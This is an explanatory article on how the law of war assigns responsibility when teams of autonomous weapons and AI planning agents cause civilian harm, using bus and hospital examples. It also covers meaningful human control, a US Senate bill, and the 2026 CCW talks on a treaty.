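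An administrator can quickly shut down a software planning agent, but its subagents may keep running on other computers, and drones may keep following its last plan. An effective shutdown has to cancel the agent's permissions, stop every subagent and withdraw tasks that robots have not yet begun. The agent's records need to show where it sent its work so that the administrator knows what is left to stop.

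## Legal responsibility for what a team does

If a stop order comes too late and civilians die, investigators and families will want to know who is responsible. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, imposes duties on people, armed forces and states, and has no category for a team of machines.

### The rules of attack

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the standard version of three rules for attacks. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian property. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* require planners to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it would break either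 of the other two rules. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the Protocol, but the core of these rules still binds them as customary law.

Distinction is harder for a group of machines because one may identify a target and another may act on it later. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service. Suppose a drone correctly reports the bus as military transport at 10:00, the soldiers get off at 10:10, and another machine attacks the bus at 10:20 because it is still on a shared list. No person chose to attack civilians, and both machines followed their instructions.

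The duty to take precautions would require someone to check the bus again before the attack. The team's designers have to decide which member does this, or each may assume that another has done it.

### Two acceptable forecasts and one hospital

Suppose two planning agents work for the same headquarters. Agent A proposes an attack on a substation that powers a military radar, and agent B proposes one on a depot that fuels army trucks. A nearby hospital gets its mains power from the substation and its generator fuel from the depot. Agent A forecasts no harm to patients because the hospital has a generator, and agent B forecasts none because the hospital has mains power. Each forecast is correct if only one attack takes place, but if both do, the hospital loses all power and twelve patients die.

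Two attacks that are each acceptable may still be acceptable together, even if they harm civilians in the same place. If each is expected to kill two civilians in one street, the total is four deaths, but the army also gains two military advantages. The attacks are harder to justify together than separately if the harms reinforce each other, as at the hospital, or if the advantages overlap, as when both attacks would disable the same radar.

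The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. Treating the strikes on the substation and the depot as separate attacks does not necessarily excuse the planners, because whoever decides on the second attack has to consider the situation the first will leave, including a hospital that depends on its generator.

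The case for assessing both attacks together is stronger if a commander orders them as parts of one operation. When Britain and Germany joined the Protocol, they declared that they would judge military advantage for an attack as a whole, not for isolated parts. An army that does this should judge civilian harm for the whole attack too.

The people who plan or decide on an attack have the duty to assess that harm. If two officers each approved one plan, the obvious person to assess the combined harm is the commander with authority over both. Government experts negotiated the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The draft calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, but does not specify who should consider the combined effects of several systems.

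Whether that person broke the law depends on the information available at the time, not on hindsight. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person could have expected from that information. For the hospital, the answer depends on how the headquarters worked.

| What the people involved could see | Who could have foreseen the deaths | Likely legal result |
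|---|---|---|
| One commander had both full plans | The commander | A breach, if comparing the plans was feasible and the deaths were excessive |
| Two officers each approved one plan, and a shared list showed both | Both officers | Depends on whether they had time to check the list |
| The commander saw only two summaries that read "no civilian harm expected" | The staff who prepared the summaries, and perhaps the commander | Depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the summaries |
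| Jamming hid each plan from the other officer | Perhaps nobody at the time | Possibly no breach by either officer, though the army must explain why both attacks could proceed |

A running total of expected deaths would not have prevented this, because the estimate for each plan was zero. The plans also need to record their assumptions, such as "the hospital has mains power". Software could then flag the depot plan as soon as anyone approved the attack on the substation, and the commander could postpone or cancel one of the two plans.

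### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in 2004 for harm caused by machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An army may use a weapon only if some person can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. A person can fairly answer only for what they could foresee and control.
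3. Neither developers nor commanders can sufficiently foresee and control what an autonomous weapon will do.
4. The weapon cannot answer for itself, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. Therefore nobody can fairly answer for these deaths, and armies should not use such weapons.

The first premise is stricter than the standard for human soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians through reasonable mistakes for which nobody deserves blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Society tolerates a small risk that a bridge will collapse, and engineers are responsible for keeping the risk within that limit. The comparison helps where testers can measure the risk, but a team's failure rate in tests may not predict its failure rate against an enemy who adapts.

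Commanders can be held responsible for more than the second and third premises suggest. A drunk driver cannot foresee which pedestrian the car will hit, but is still to blame for driving. A commander who launches a team without a good idea of what it might do has likewise made a reckless choice.

It is harder to convict that commander of a war crime, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness is seldom enough. Commanders can also be guilty if they should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to act, but this rule does not fit machines, which cannot commit crimes.

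Developers can be held legally responsible for defects they knew about or test results they concealed. But American courts often protect contractors who built equipment to the government's specifications. If several companies supplied the drones and another supplied the orchestrator, each can also argue that the fault arose in another company's product.

International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even when no individual is guilty. The *Rolling text* also rules out transferring responsibility to machines. However, a state normally owes compensation only if it has broken a rule, and victims can rarely force it to pay. If two reasonable decisions destroy the hospital's power supply, the state may not have broken any rule. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even without proof of fault. Her proposal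 would cover the harm to the hospital but would not punish anyone.

These replies narrow the gap in responsibility that Sparrow described but don't close it. Someone can usually be held responsible for deploying the machines, but a criminal conviction may be impossible and compensation may be uncertain.

The hospital case also shows that a responsibility gap can arise even when machines behave predictably. Both agents did exactly what their designers expected, but the knowledge needed to foresee the deaths was scattered across the headquarters. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, called this the *problem of many hands*. An army can reduce it by naming one person in advance to assess combined effects. That person also needs the full plans, enough time to review them and the authority to reject them, because otherwise their approval is a formality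 that only settles who will be blamed.

### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase *meaningful human control* in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used it again in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November. The phrase has no agreed definition. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions: the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, and at least one person must understand both the system's abilities and their own moral responsibility for it.

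The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets the American standard, requiring designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have kept "appropriate" flexible so that the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon may be enough, even if nobody controls it manually.

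A person can meet the standard of judgment without meeting the standard of control, or the reverse. An officer who studies a plan for an hour and then launches twelve drones that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but has little control after the launch. An operator who can stop any drone has control, but exercises little judgment if he or she approves every request within two seconds. The commander of a team needs to exercise judgment before the launch and keep some control afterwards.

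The expert group included both ideas in its 2025 draft, which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but states still disagree about what that requires. Just before the group adopted its final report, Turkey said the wording should not be read as requiring constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026. Days later, Russia told a preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

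The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The White House ordered another update in 2026, but the 2023 version still appeared to be in force in late July, when Just Security published an argument about how the Pentagon should update the directive's definitions. The review may have produced a new text since then.

It is unclear which level either standard applies to. The directive refers to weapon systems and to engagements, which must stay within the time and area the commander intended. It does not specify whether twelve linked drones count as one system or twelve. The level determines which mistakes the person can catch.

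| Level | What a person must judge | What the person could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each machine | Whether this drone is fit for the task | Harm that arises from how the drones interact |
| Each engagement | Whether this attack is lawful | The hospital, unless both plans are visible |
| The whole operation | Whether the combined effects are acceptable | One bus that has gone back to carrying civilians |

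The law is best read as requiring people to exercise judgment over both individual engagements and the whole operation, though not necessarily the same people. The rules of attack apply to each attack, so a commander cannot meet them by giving one general approval at the start. Feasible precautions should also include finding out what else the army plans to do nearby.

### The Senate committee's proposal

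On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write much of the Pentagon's policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses.

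Those records would help investigators reconstruct the bus attack if they covered the shared list as well as each machine. They would help less with the hospital if each agent recorded only its own reasons. The bill would also prohibit autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

The committee broadly supports autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the systems work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which might leave it too few people to do the work.

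A committee's draft becomes law only if both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it. The draft also called for a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. On 30 November the leaders of Project Agincourt still planned to consult Congress about such a command's powers, which suggests Congress had not yet settled at least that part. Until the other provisions become law, the Pentagon can change its own policy without a vote in Congress.

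### What the Geneva texts require of groups

Under the *Rolling text*, several weapons can count as one lethal autonomous weapon system if they and their supporting technology form a "functionally integrated combination" that can find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved in those steps. A swarm that runs shared software could therefore count as a single system. It is less clear whether two swarms that only exchange sightings through a server would count as one system or two.

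Whether a swarm counts as one system or several affects how strict the draft's other rules are. The draft requires states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system can carry out autonomously. If the limit is three engagements, a swarm of twelve drones could carry out three as a single system, or 36 if each drone is a separate system. The draft also requires that people can anticipate and control a system's effects, but it has no separate rule for effects that several systems produce together.

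The expert group agreed its final text on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, mentions that the text includes limits on scale, types of target, duration and area, but doesn't mention a limit on the number of engagements. The final definition excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific target and the time.

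The chairman explained on 4 September that people can also choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. If a commander picks one column of vehicles and the time of the attack, but lets the drones divide the vehicles among themselves, the drones might fall outside the definition. If the commander tells them to find any tanks in an area, they fall within it. Coordination among the drones does not by itself change whether they meet the definition. It is uncertain whether they meet it if a person picks the column but the drones choose the exact moment of attack, as in some Ukrainian missions.

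Negotiators dropped several provisions that matter for groups. France told the September meeting that the final report lacked limits on how far a system may change its own mission parameters. According to the Japanese report, the Red Cross also regretted that a widely supported ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons was missing. Such a ban could have been especially important for groups, since predicting each member's behaviour may not be enough to predict the group's.

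### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

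Support had grown slightly since the previous year, when the vote was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). But the call for "an instrument" did not specify a binding treaty. At the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

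The First Committee decides by majority, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision there. The main participants took different positions before and during the conference.

| Participant | What it sought | Its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 | States could apply and amend it quickly, and nobody had shown a need for new legal limits |
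| Russia | Further discussion, with each state choosing its own methods of control | Existing law already applies in full |
| China | A mandate that every state could accept | Rules for new technology should develop within the CCW by consensus |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol, with a draft in 2027 after 25 days of talks | Negotiators should settle the remaining issues instead of repeating the debate |
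| Red Cross | A binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people | It is hard to imagine realistic combat in which targeting people this way would not risk serious violations |

The conference ended on 21 November. According to the Japanese report, which draws on the official final document, the states endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed and told the group to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. It will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

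The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Red Cross regretted that the states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument. But it postpones the main dispute, and the states that oppose a treaty can still block one in 2028. The CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003.

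Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it. By May 2026, 111 of the 128 states in the CCW had joined its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. If the United States and Russia, which are both developing autonomous weapons, stayed out of a protocol on such weapons, it would not apply to them, though the existing rules of attack still would.

The expert group meets next on 1 March 2027. It could make its text clearer, whether or not the text becomes binding, by stating when linked machines count as one system and by requiring a named person to assess their combined effects.
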